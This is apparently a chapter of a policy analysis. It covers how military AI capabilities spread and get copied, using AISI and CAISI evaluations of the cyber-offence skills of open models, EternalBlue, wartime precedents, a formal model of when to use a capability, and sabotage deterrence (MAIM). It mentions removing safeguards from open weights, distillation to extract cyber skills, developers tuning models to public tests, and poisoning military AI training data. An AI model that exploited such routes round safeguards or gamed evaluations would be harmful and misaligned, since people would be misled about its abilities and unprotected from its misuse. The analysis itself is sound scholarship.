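A military can copy a model without stealing it if the developer releases the weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody can monitor them.

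The lag between these open models and the leading companies' closed models is a rough measure of how fast others catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

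In its July 2026 study, AISI tested cyber skills, which are closer to military use. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

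AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far in the simulated attack than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was released.

AISI warned that its results cover only cyber capabilities. It also did not assume that open models would keep up with closed ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had measured.

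Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open model they had seen. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome web browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

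*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of such help. The explanation is plausible, but blocking answers may only delay the copying. By October, Anthropic was accusing another Chinese company, Zhipu, of extracting cyber skills from American models to build GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber operations and found that it could build complete exploits.

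All these lags are measured from one public release to another. A state that secretly uses a model for months before anyone else hears of it has a longer lead than the measured lag, and an opponent with unreleased models of its own may be closer behind. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, which makes a follower's model look more capable than it is.

The opponent might also make the same discovery without copying anything. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered it and kept it secret, but academics discovered it independently a few years later. A sufficiently good AI system might find such technical secrets without help from spies, in which case even perfect security would not preserve the holder's lead.

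### EternalBlue

The best-known case of a state losing control of a software weapon is EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing that let an attacker run a program on someone else's computer without that person clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

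In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members have never been publicly identified, began publishing NSA hacking tools. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

Within weeks of the April 2017 leak of EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, others were using it in major attacks. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, a program called WannaCry used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry locked users' files and displayed a demand for payment, and it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

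On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It first reached its victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks using stolen passwords and two related NSA tools, one of them EternalBlue. It also crippled companies far from Ukraine, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and even hit Russian firms. An American government estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion.

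Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A state can therefore remain vulnerable for months after it learns how an attack works. In the air-defence example, the opponent would have to patch every radar site during the war, and might not be able to switch the sites off to do so.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had been using a version of an NSA tool called DoublePulsar since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked it. Buckeye delivered it with its own attack program, which exploited one of the same Windows flaws as other NSA tools. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably rebuilt the tools from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. In 2021 another security company, Check Point, reported that a different Chinese group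 had cloned an NSA tool as early as 2014.

The NSA may not have known about either copy. A state that uses a cyber weapon can therefore lose its monopoly without noticing and keep making plans that assume it still has one.

EternalBlue was unusually easy to reuse because computers worldwide ran the same versions of Windows. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, was much more specialised. By late 2010 it had spread to about 100,000 computers, but it damaged only equipment arranged in a particular way. Criminals soon reused one of its methods for getting into Windows, but the part that damaged centrifuges was of little use to anyone without a similar target and detailed knowledge of it.

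The air-defence software probably resembles Stuxnet more than EternalBlue. An opponent could reuse any general skill it has at finding flaws, but would still have to find its own way into the holder's network.

### What an opponent cannot copy

Software spreads much faster than the weapons that states have copied in the past. The table compares several cases, using the date each warship or aircraft entered service.

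| Capability | Leader | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship armed mainly with heavy guns | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Almost 3 years |
| Atomic bomb (first test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Modern stealth fighter | United States (F-22), December 2005 | China (J-20), 2017 | More than 11 years |
| General AI capability | Best closed models | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
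| AI cyber skills | Best closed models | Two open models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| EternalBlue after its leak | Shadow Brokers, April 2017 | WannaCry, May 2017 | 4 weeks |

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares attempts to copy the battleship and the stealth fighter. Germany could match Britain's new battleship quickly because its industry already had most of the necessary skills. China found the F-22 much harder to imitate, despite extensive spying. The Gillis argue that weapons have become so complex that blueprints no longer contain enough of the knowledge needed to make them. The rest comes from engineers' experience and how their organisations work together. For years China had to fit its J-20 with Russian engines because it struggled to make good enough ones itself.

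An AI model is a partial exception to the Gillis' argument, because a thief can run it without understanding how it works. But the argument still applies to most of the other things an armed force needs to win a war with the model.

Computing power is one of these. If the holder has ten times as many chips as the opponent, it can search about ten times as many satellite images in an hour, even if both use the same model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes a large and growing shortage of computing power in China, caused by American export controls, which China tries to reduce by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. According to the Straits Times article, distillation can make a model cheaper to run but cannot remove the need for advanced chips.

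Pruet and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a tenfold advantage in computing power would be decisive. They propose measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how long its government would need to redirect civilian computers in an emergency. The second measure could matter more in a short war, because a country with more chips might lose its advantage if most of them were running civilian services when the fighting started.

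An armed force has to learn how to use what it has copied. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or requires armed forces to reorganise. Aircraft carriers spread slowly for both reasons. Every navy could see what a carrier looked like, but few could afford one and learn to launch large air attacks from it. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz expected civilian technology to spread quickly, giving the first military user only a short lead, and specialised military systems to spread more slowly.

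Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whom Pruet and his colleagues interviewed, also thought AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared an unprepared force to someone who sits down to a feast with his jaw wired shut. A lack of preparation can slow the holder as well as the copier. If the holder's air force takes a year to trust the software, an opponent six months behind may catch up before the holder benefits from it.

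Even an opponent that copies nothing may be able to reduce the holder's lead. The RAND paper *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how AI might affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. According to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, the RAND team expects large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons to become more competitive with small numbers of expensive ones. An opponent can't copy drones and munitions the way it can copy software, but it may have more factories than the holder, and the need to manufacture these weapons would then work in its favour.

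The RAND team expects AI to make targets easier to find, but also to help armed forces deceive whoever is looking for them. The team still prefers a mixed command system in which senior officers set the aims and junior officers decide how to achieve them, which depends on years of training. It expects AI to strengthen cyber defence in the long run, although attackers will always be able to get into some networks.

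Burdette and his colleagues call their assessment preliminary. It concerns the long-term direction of military competition more than the next six months of a particular war. They advise the United States not to count on being first to give it an unassailable lead, and to invest in advantages that will last against opponents who adapt.

In the earlier bargaining illustration, the holder attacked only if it expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to below about 0.57. If a round lasts a year, the opponent could probably obtain a comparable model by the next one. But if the holder's chips, drones and trained crews would still give it a 0.65 chance of winning, it would do better to bargain, even if it were certain to lose its monopoly on the model. A government that watches only the gap between AI models could easily attack over an expected loss that would not have mattered much.

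### Copies for the owner and promises to delete them

Software is also easy for its owner to copy. The United States needed more than a decade to build fewer than 200 F-22s, but a state with a better targeting model could install it on thousands of compatible drones overnight and give it to its allies the next morning. In 2022 a Pentagon official said SpaceX had countered Russian jamming of its Starlink satellite service in Ukraine by changing its code within about a day.

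Because software can be copied quickly, the holder's lead could appear along a whole front almost at once. An opponent would have years to watch a rival build a fleet of new aircraft, but it might not learn about a software update until the attack. Its estimate of the holder's strength would then be badly out of date, which makes a bargain harder to reach.

To use every copy of a military AI model, its holder needs enough chips to run them all and enough weapons to act on what they find. Sharing the model with allies gives spies more places to steal it from, and an ally that later changes sides can keep its copy.

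A promise not to copy a model, or to delete it, is very hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to check on the other. Inspectors can count missiles and visit the factories that make them, but a model's weights fit on a pocket-sized disk and can be copied without using up scarce material.

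Inspectors could check that a particular computer no longer holds the file. For example, they could fill its entire memory with random numbers and then have it send them back, which it could do only if it had overwritten everything else. But this check would not detect copies on other computers. Even a state that deleted every copy would still have the engineers, and perhaps the data, needed to train a replacement.

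If the holder offered to delete the air-defence software in return for a province, the opponent would therefore have to assume the holder might have kept a copy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a similar problem with much more powerful AI. It considers preventive war especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use such a system to dominate its rivals.

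Chips are easier to inspect than files. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could later check whether a country had secretly trained a large model. This might reveal an opponent trying to catch up through its own research, because training a leading model takes a great many chips for weeks or months. It would be much less useful against theft, since running a stolen model takes far fewer chips and a small targeting model may need only one. An agreement that has to work during a war would probably need to limit things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as the aircraft and missile launchers within range of the border.

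## How the risk of copying changes when a capability is used

An opponent can copy military software that its owner has never used, for example by bribing an engineer or breaking into a company's servers. It can also copy software after seeing it used in an attack, as the Buckeye hackers probably did when they rebuilt NSA tools from recorded network traffic. The owner loses little by using the software now if thieves will probably get it anyway, but has reason to save it for a more important occasion if nobody is likely to copy it until they see it work.

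### A rule for when to act

Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a simple mathematical model of this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. The holder has a way into an opponent's computers, and in each period it sees how much it could gain by using that access now, a gain called the stakes. The holder doesn't know what the stakes will be in later periods, only how likely they are to be high or low.

Persistence, P, is the chance that the capability will still work next period if the holder leaves it unused, and stealth, S, is the same chance if the holder uses it now. A capability can have high stealth in this sense even if the opponent notices the attack, as long as the opponent can't stop the next one.

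Call today's stakes s, the weight the holder puts on the next period w, and the value of having a working capability V. If the holder acts, it gains s now and keeps the capability with probability S, which is worth s + wSV. If it waits, it gains nothing now and keeps the capability with probability P, which is worth wPV. The holder is indifferent when these are equal. The stakes at that point are the threshold T, above which it should act:

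T = wV(P − S)

The difference P − S measures how much using the capability shortens its life. If use does not shorten it, the threshold is zero and the holder should act at every opportunity.

V depends on the threshold too. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder then acts with probability 1 − T, and gains (1 + T)/2 on average when it does, so

V = (1 − T)[(1 + T)/2 + wSV] + T × wPV

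Replacing V with T/(w(P − S)) and rearranging leaves T² − 2kT + 1 = 0, where k = (1 − wS)/(w(P − S)). One solution is above 1, which is higher than the stakes can ever be. The other is the threshold:

T = k − √(k² − 1)

The table shows the results when w is 0.9.

| Capability | P | S | Threshold | How often the holder would act | Average stakes when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to steal, easy to copy or counter after use | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 47% of periods | 0.76 |
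| Easy to steal, easy to copy or counter after use | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 83% of periods | 0.58 |
| Hard to steal, likely to survive use | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 74% of periods | 0.63 |

A holder that expects its capability to be stolen should use it early and often, even when it has little to gain. But if the opponent will learn to copy the capability only from an attack, the holder should pass up about half its opportunities to attack.

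The second row slightly understates the case for waiting, because a thief can also steal the capability in a period when the holder uses it, so a high risk of theft should lower stealth as well. If S falls in proportion to P, to about 0.11, the threshold is 0.20 instead of 0.17, which is still far below 0.53.

A holder that saves its capability for high stakes will tend to first use it in a serious crisis or at a critical point in a war, when the opponent is most likely to see the attack as crossing a limit. Axelrod and Iliev warn governments not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times, since a potential attacker may be holding back a more effective one.

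This matters more if a few occasions are far more important than the rest, as is common in international politics. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. If each face is worth its own number, a holder with the numbers in the first row should wait for a 4 or higher. If the faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it should wait for a 5 or a 6.

### Persistence and stealth in practice

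The model is only useful if the holder can estimate persistence (P) and stealth (S). For persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cite research which found that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of security flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. An attack that relied on such a flaw would have had a persistence close to 1. For stealth, they cite a finding that zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, lasted 312 days on average.

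Both figures come from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev expected a growing market for zero-day flaws to lower persistence, because more people would look for each flaw and might sell it to the intended victim. Holders would then use their flaws sooner. AI models that search code quickly should also lower persistence, probably by more, since the attacker, the defender and the software company can all run them on the same program.

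When an attack reveals a flaw, the opponent can repair the flaw but doesn't obtain the weights of the AI model that found it. The model may therefore have high stealth even if each attack has low stealth. A holder whose model can find another way into the opponent's systems within days is closer to the third row of the table than to the first, and has less reason to save any particular attack. If the opponent responded to an attack by disconnecting its radars from the network, the model would have nothing to break into, and the holder would move back towards the first row.

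Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several past cases. They think Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had low persistence because it relied on four separate zero-day flaws, any of which someone might have repaired. Its designers made it stealthy enough to go unnoticed for 17 months. The model implies early use when persistence is low, stealth is good and the stakes are high, and Axelrod and Iliev think this is what happened with Stuxnet. They describe Iran's later attack on 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco as hasty and easy to notice, and attribute its timing to Iran's urgent wish to show that it was not passive. These cases are weak tests of the model because nobody measured the stakes beforehand, so a researcher can explain almost any early attack by saying the stakes must have been high.

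A case outside computing gives a better test because Axelrod and Iliev thought the timing was wrong. In September 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Manufacturers need rare earths for electronics and cars, and China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but other countries then began investing in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a long-lasting source of pressure on a fairly minor dispute.

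Later events do not support this. China restricted rare-earth exports again in April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, and some carmakers soon had to stop production lines. Other countries had known about their weakness for almost 15 years without building enough mines and refineries. A capability's owner loses much less by revealing it if the remedy is slow and expensive. An opponent can repair a flaw in its air-defence software in days, but might need years to replace badly designed radars.

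### What the model leaves out

The opponent makes no decisions in this model. Axelrod and Iliev accept that the holder should subtract political and other losses from its expected gain, but they don't model retaliation. If every use provoked retaliation that reduced the holder's gain by R, the threshold would become R + wV(P − S), with a lower V because the capability would be worth less.

The model also assumes that a lost capability is worth nothing to anyone, but an opponent that copies it may use it against the original holder. If the holder can lose the capability only through copying, and the opponent's copy then does harm L in total, the threshold becomes w(V + L)(P − S). The table sets R to 0.3 and L to 1, which is the most the holder could gain on any one occasion.

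| Capability | Basic threshold | With retaliation | With harm from the opponent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to steal, easy to copy after use | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Easy to steal, easy to copy after use | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Hard to steal, likely to survive use | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

When a capability is likely to be stolen, retaliation more than doubles the threshold for using it. Likely theft therefore encourages attacks mainly against opponents that cannot retaliate strongly. Fear that the opponent will copy the capability makes a large difference when using it would cause the copying, but hardly any when theft is likely, because holding back would do little to prevent a copy.

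Axelrod and Iliev also assume that using the capability does not change the stakes in later periods, though they say this could be wrong over short intervals. It is often wrong in a war, because a successful attack might end the fighting, and a side that saves its best weapon might lose before a better occasion comes. If the holder thinks it may soon be defeated and cuts w from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold in the first row drops from 0.53 to 0.22. A losing state therefore has reason to use even a capability that is hard to steal.

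The rival may have a capability of its own and face the same choice. Waiting then becomes more dangerous for each side, because the other may attack first. Axelrod and Iliev leave this case for later research. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, partly addresses it. The model starts from the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does. In its version, one or both players may also secretly have a cyber capability against missiles.

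### Radar-jamming foil

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany each developed the same simple way of blinding radar, and each held it back for fear that the other would copy it. The British version, called Window, consisted of metal-coated strips cut to half the wavelength of the enemy's radar. A bundle weighing a few pounds, thrown from an aircraft, produced much the same echo as a bomber.

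In *The Hinge of Fate*, Churchill describes the dispute over Window, strips that could blind radar, after successful secret trials in early 1942. Bomber crews wanted to use it at once. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep it secret until someone had found a countermeasure, because German bombers could use the same strips against British radar.

Churchill, then prime minister, met the heads of both commands on 22 June 1943. They guessed that the Germans had already thought of the device. But the German bomber force had declined and British attacks on Germany were growing, so Britain now had more to gain from Window than Germany did. The experts expected it to cut bomber losses by more than a third. Those present agreed to use it as soon as German imitation could no longer interfere with operations in Sicily, and Britain hurried to prepare countermeasures for its own radars.

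In the model's terms, an enemy copy would now do less harm, and the stakes had risen because more bombers were at risk. Britain could therefore justify using the capability without believing that the secret would last.

British aircraft first dropped the strips in a raid on Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The British lost 12 of 791 bombers, according to *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of an RAF history. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* compares that 1.5 percent loss rate with 7.2 percent in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier. In three more raids over the next ten days, the rate rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent.

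German controllers had been guiding individual fighters towards individual bombers, but the false echoes made this impossible. The controllers soon noticed that the cloud of strips showed the bomber force's route, and they broadcast the force's position so that fighters could join it and look for targets themselves. By early 1944 most German night fighters also carried a new radar that the strips did not affect. Average British losses over Germany reached 6.3 percent in January.

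Churchill claims that losses never returned to their level before Window. The January figure contradicts him, since Bomber Command lost about 4.7 percent of its aircraft per raid in its spring campaign against the Ruhr, before Window was used. But other things had changed besides Window, and O'Dell attributes much of the German recovery to equipment that tracked the radar signals British bombers emitted.

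Window lost its effectiveness over about six months, more because of German countermeasures than because of Germany copying it. Germany dropped its own strips over Britain from the autumn of 1943 but had too few bombers left to benefit much.

Britain lost more bombers because it waited to use Window. It lost 872 bombers, most with crews of seven, in the Ruhr campaign between March and July 1943. If Window would have saved a third of these, the delay led to the loss of about 290 aircraft. The true figure is probably lower, because German defences would also have started adapting sooner.

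Secrecy harmed Germany more than Britain. When Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, saw the results of German trials in 1942, he banned further experiments, including work on countermeasures, in case the British heard about them. The ban helped to leave Germany unprepared when Britain used Window, whereas Britain had already prepared its own radars in case Germany copied it. A government that hides a capability from its own defenders can't prepare them for an enemy with the same idea. Someone who runs the air-defence software in secret should at least let the people who guard the holder's radars test it on those radars.

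### Gas at Ypres and Loos

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from thousands of cylinders. The gas drifted over the French lines, and soldiers without masks choked or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The German command had treated the attack mainly as a trial and had few reserves ready to exploit it, and the infantry stopped after advancing a few kilometres.

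Allied troops improvised masks within days of the German chlorine attack. Britain copied the weapon and released a similar quantity of chlorine at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September, 156 days after the attack. A weak wind blew some of the gas back over British trenches. The British took the town but failed to break through.

Germany had given up the surprise for a small gain, and it had underestimated the harm it would suffer if the Allies copied its use of gas. The wind on that part of the front usually blows from the west, so gas clouds were more useful to the Allies than to Germany.

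But Germany would have had difficulty keeping the secret until it had more reserves. The cylinders had been in the front-line trenches for weeks while the Germans waited for a suitable wind, and a German deserter described them to the French about a week before the attack. The French did little with the warning, but they might have taken the next one more seriously. A capability that is safe in a laboratory can become easy to discover once an army starts distributing it. An armed force that has just installed its software at dozens of bases will therefore be under pressure to use it soon.

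### Too few tanks

Britain first used tanks on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. It had about 50 ready, and roughly a third of them broke down or got stuck before the attack began. The rest frightened some German units and helped capture several villages, but they didn't break the German line.

Ernest Swinton, an officer who helped develop the tank, had argued in February 1916 that Britain should wait until it had enough tanks for one large surprise attack, rather than use them in small numbers as they left the factory. French officials also asked for a delay because they were building their own tanks. Douglas Haig, the British commander, wanted any help he could get in an offensive that had already caused several hundred thousand casualties. Critics have accused him ever since of wasting a decisive surprise.

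The critics' case depends on low stealth, for which the evidence is poor. Germany was slow to copy the tank. It built only about 20 of its main model, which first fought in March 1918, and used more captured British tanks than German ones. German commanders were unimpressed by what they had seen on the Somme and gave tanks low priority. At Cambrai in November 1917, 14 months after Britain first used tanks, nearly 400 British fighting tanks still surprised the defenders and advanced up to 8 kilometres in a day. German counterattacks soon recovered most of the ground, which suggests that a massed attack might not have been decisive in 1916 either.

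Haig's defenders point out that engineers learned from the early tank attacks which parts broke, and officers learned how tanks and infantry could work together. Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out this kind of learning, because a capability in the model can survive use but cannot improve through it.

The chance to learn how military AI performs in practice could be a strong reason to use it early. The holder of the air-defence software can test it on recordings, but it can't be sure how real operators will react when their screens go blank. A small attack would show how they react, but it would also give the opponent information about the software. The side that can retrain its model or rearrange its radars faster will benefit more.

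### Why secret capabilities make poor threats

A holder that is saving its capability might still try to benefit from it by threatening to use it. Lindsay and Gartzke explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this rarely works well for cyber capabilities. A nuclear power can advertise its missiles because knowing about them does not enable an opponent to stop them, but a state that reveals how it can break into a network gives the opponent a chance to repair or rearrange that network. Cyber operations are therefore more useful when carried out than when threatened, and the reverse is true of nuclear weapons.

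It is dangerous for one state to have a secret way to disable another's nuclear command system, because each may expect the other to back down. The vulnerable state keeps making threats it believes it can carry out. The state with the capability thinks those threats are empty but can't explain why without losing its advantage.

The United States had a programme of this kind in the 1980s, Canopy Wing, to disrupt the command of Soviet forces. An American soldier sold documents about it to East German intelligence, whose former officers later said that the Soviet side had prepared countermeasures. If they are right, the United States lost part of the capability without using it or gaining anything from threatening to use it.

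Some secret capabilities are still worth revealing. *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long's study of long peacetime rivalries, describes a trade-off between political gain and effectiveness in war. A state must reveal a capability to win concessions with it, but the opponent may then counter it. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the opponent can find a countermeasure.

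The earlier bargaining example can illustrate this trade-off. The two sides could not agree because the holder of the air-defence software had a 0.8 chance of winning, while the opponent still thought the odds were even. Suppose the holder proves what its software can do by switching off a few radars for ten minutes. The opponent then repairs some of the damage to its defences, which cuts the holder's chance of winning to 0.65. Both sides now know the odds. If each side's cost of fighting is still 0.1, both would prefer any settlement that gives the holder a share between 0.55 and 0.75 to war.

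The demonstration has made peace possible, but the holder may prefer to keep the software secret and fight, which is worth 0.70 to it. Revealing the software is better only if the holder expects to obtain nearly everything the opponent would concede, since a settlement in the middle of the bargaining range would give it 0.65. If the repairs had cut its chance of winning only to 0.75, a settlement in the middle would give it 0.75, and it would do better to reveal the software and bargain. The more easily the opponent could counter a secret capability after a warning, the more reason the holder has to attack.

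The holder may be able to reveal less by showing that a capability exists without showing how it works. The United States did this in 1988 when it acknowledged the F-117 stealth aircraft, which had been in service for five years. The Soviet Union could not learn how to detect the aircraft just from knowing that it existed. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 among its studies of how governments can deliberately reveal capabilities. An article in War on the Rocks proposes similar selective revelation for cyber threats, so that a state can prove its skill without giving up everything it could use.

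A state with an AI model that finds flaws quickly could demonstrate one attack, let the opponent repair that flaw, and threaten to use others. This would meet Green and Long's condition about duplication, since the state could replace the flaw it had revealed. But the threat would work only if the opponent believed that the model could keep finding flaws. The opponent could also search its own network with a similar model or disconnect its most important radars. It would have less time to do either in a war than in the peacetime rivalries that Green and Long studied, which makes a demonstration safer for the state that holds the capability. However, a state that expects to bomb the same radars within days has little reason to warn the opponent.

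## What the weaker side does: sabotage, preventive attack and nuclear threats

An opponent that hears about the air-defence software while the holder is still building it can concede the disputed province, copy the software, sabotage the project, go to war before the software is ready, or threaten to use nuclear weapons. If it learns about the software only when its radars stop working, it can no longer attack early and has to choose among the remaining options during a war it will probably lose.

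### Conceding or catching up

Conceding is often the weaker side's least damaging option. In the earlier bargaining example, the opponent could expect between 0.4 and 0.6 of the territory when the odds were even, and between 0.1 and 0.3 once the software gave the holder a 0.8 chance of winning. Even 0.1 is no worse than what it could expect from fighting at those odds.

But a concession can weaken the state that makes it. In September 1938, under pressure from Britain and France, Czechoslovakia gave up its mainly German-speaking borderlands to Germany, including most of its fortifications against a German attack. German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later. If the disputed province contains the opponent's best radar sites, giving it up might only make the next demand harder to refuse.

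If the weaker side copied the software, it could avoid conceding. But copying takes time, and the stronger side may attack earlier than planned if it catches the weaker side's spies in its network.

### Sabotage

Sabotage gives the weaker side more time, and it doesn't have to reach the AI model itself. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists several ways to attack military AI, including poisoning its training data, fooling its sensors, cutting its communications and damaging its hardware. It also describes the people who use the system as more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, since an attacker can trick them into giving away access.

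In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of Congress played the American government and an AI agent played China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the exercise's designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent chose to corrupt the AI-enabled logistics that American forces depended on. The exercise is weak evidence of what China would do in a war, because an agent trained this way will tend to repeat what China has done before. But the choice makes sense, since an army that can't trust its supply data may have to stop and check everything by hand.

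The value of sabotage depends on how long it delays the software. In the bargaining example, a settlement in the middle of the range gives the opponent 0.5 of the territory while the odds are even and 0.2 once the software works, so each round of delay is worth 0.3. The opponent could easily lose less than that by poisoning a data set. Bombing the developer's data centre might start a war in which the opponent loses 0.1 in every round. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, those losses total 1, so the bombing would have to delay the software by about four rounds to be worthwhile.

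### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using sabotage as a deterrent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and no state would make the attempt because every state expects this response.

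The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. Rivals would have reason to act because the project's owner could threaten their survival if it succeeded, and every state would be in danger if the owner lost control of the AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy. To keep this situation stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

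They distinguish a capability that lets a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence from one that would give it complete dominance. The air-defence software is at most the first kind. A rival would have less reason to risk war over it than over the second kind, but sabotaging it would also be less risky.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument for deterrence by sabotage into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it 60 percent likely that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, 60 percent likely that the United States will back down instead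 of risking a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent. The figures are personal guesses, but the calculation shows how a plausible-sounding threat can fail at several points.

The first problem is that a country may not know how far its rival's AI has advanced. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that either country's intelligence about the other's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney replies that American companies probably can't keep Chinese spies from following their work, and that even a rapid acceleration in AI progress would probably take months or years. He concedes that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China. His reply is also much weaker for the air-defence software than for superintelligence, because a small team could train a targeting model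 on a modest number of chips without building anything visible to satellites.

Delaney suggests that anyone who wants to strengthen MAIM should avoid giving AI projects the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and disable them without bombs. But a spy who can see inside a project may also be able to steal the model. A state that followed this advice would make attacks on its data centres less likely by shortening its lead.

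Another objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but a state can enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, and no single step may seem worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. No NATO country has said exactly when it would shoot down an intruding Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew none ever would. A rival could also show its limits by starting with small cyberattacks and gradually increasing the pressure.

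Gradual pressure can send this message only if the target recognises the pressure. Saboteurs usually try to hide their work, and the Atlantic Council warns that complex military AI will sometimes fail by itself in ways that are hard to distinguish from foreign interference. If sabotage makes a training run collapse, the laboratory may spend weeks looking for a bug. During a war, engineers could also blame the enemy for an ordinary fault, and their government could retaliate.

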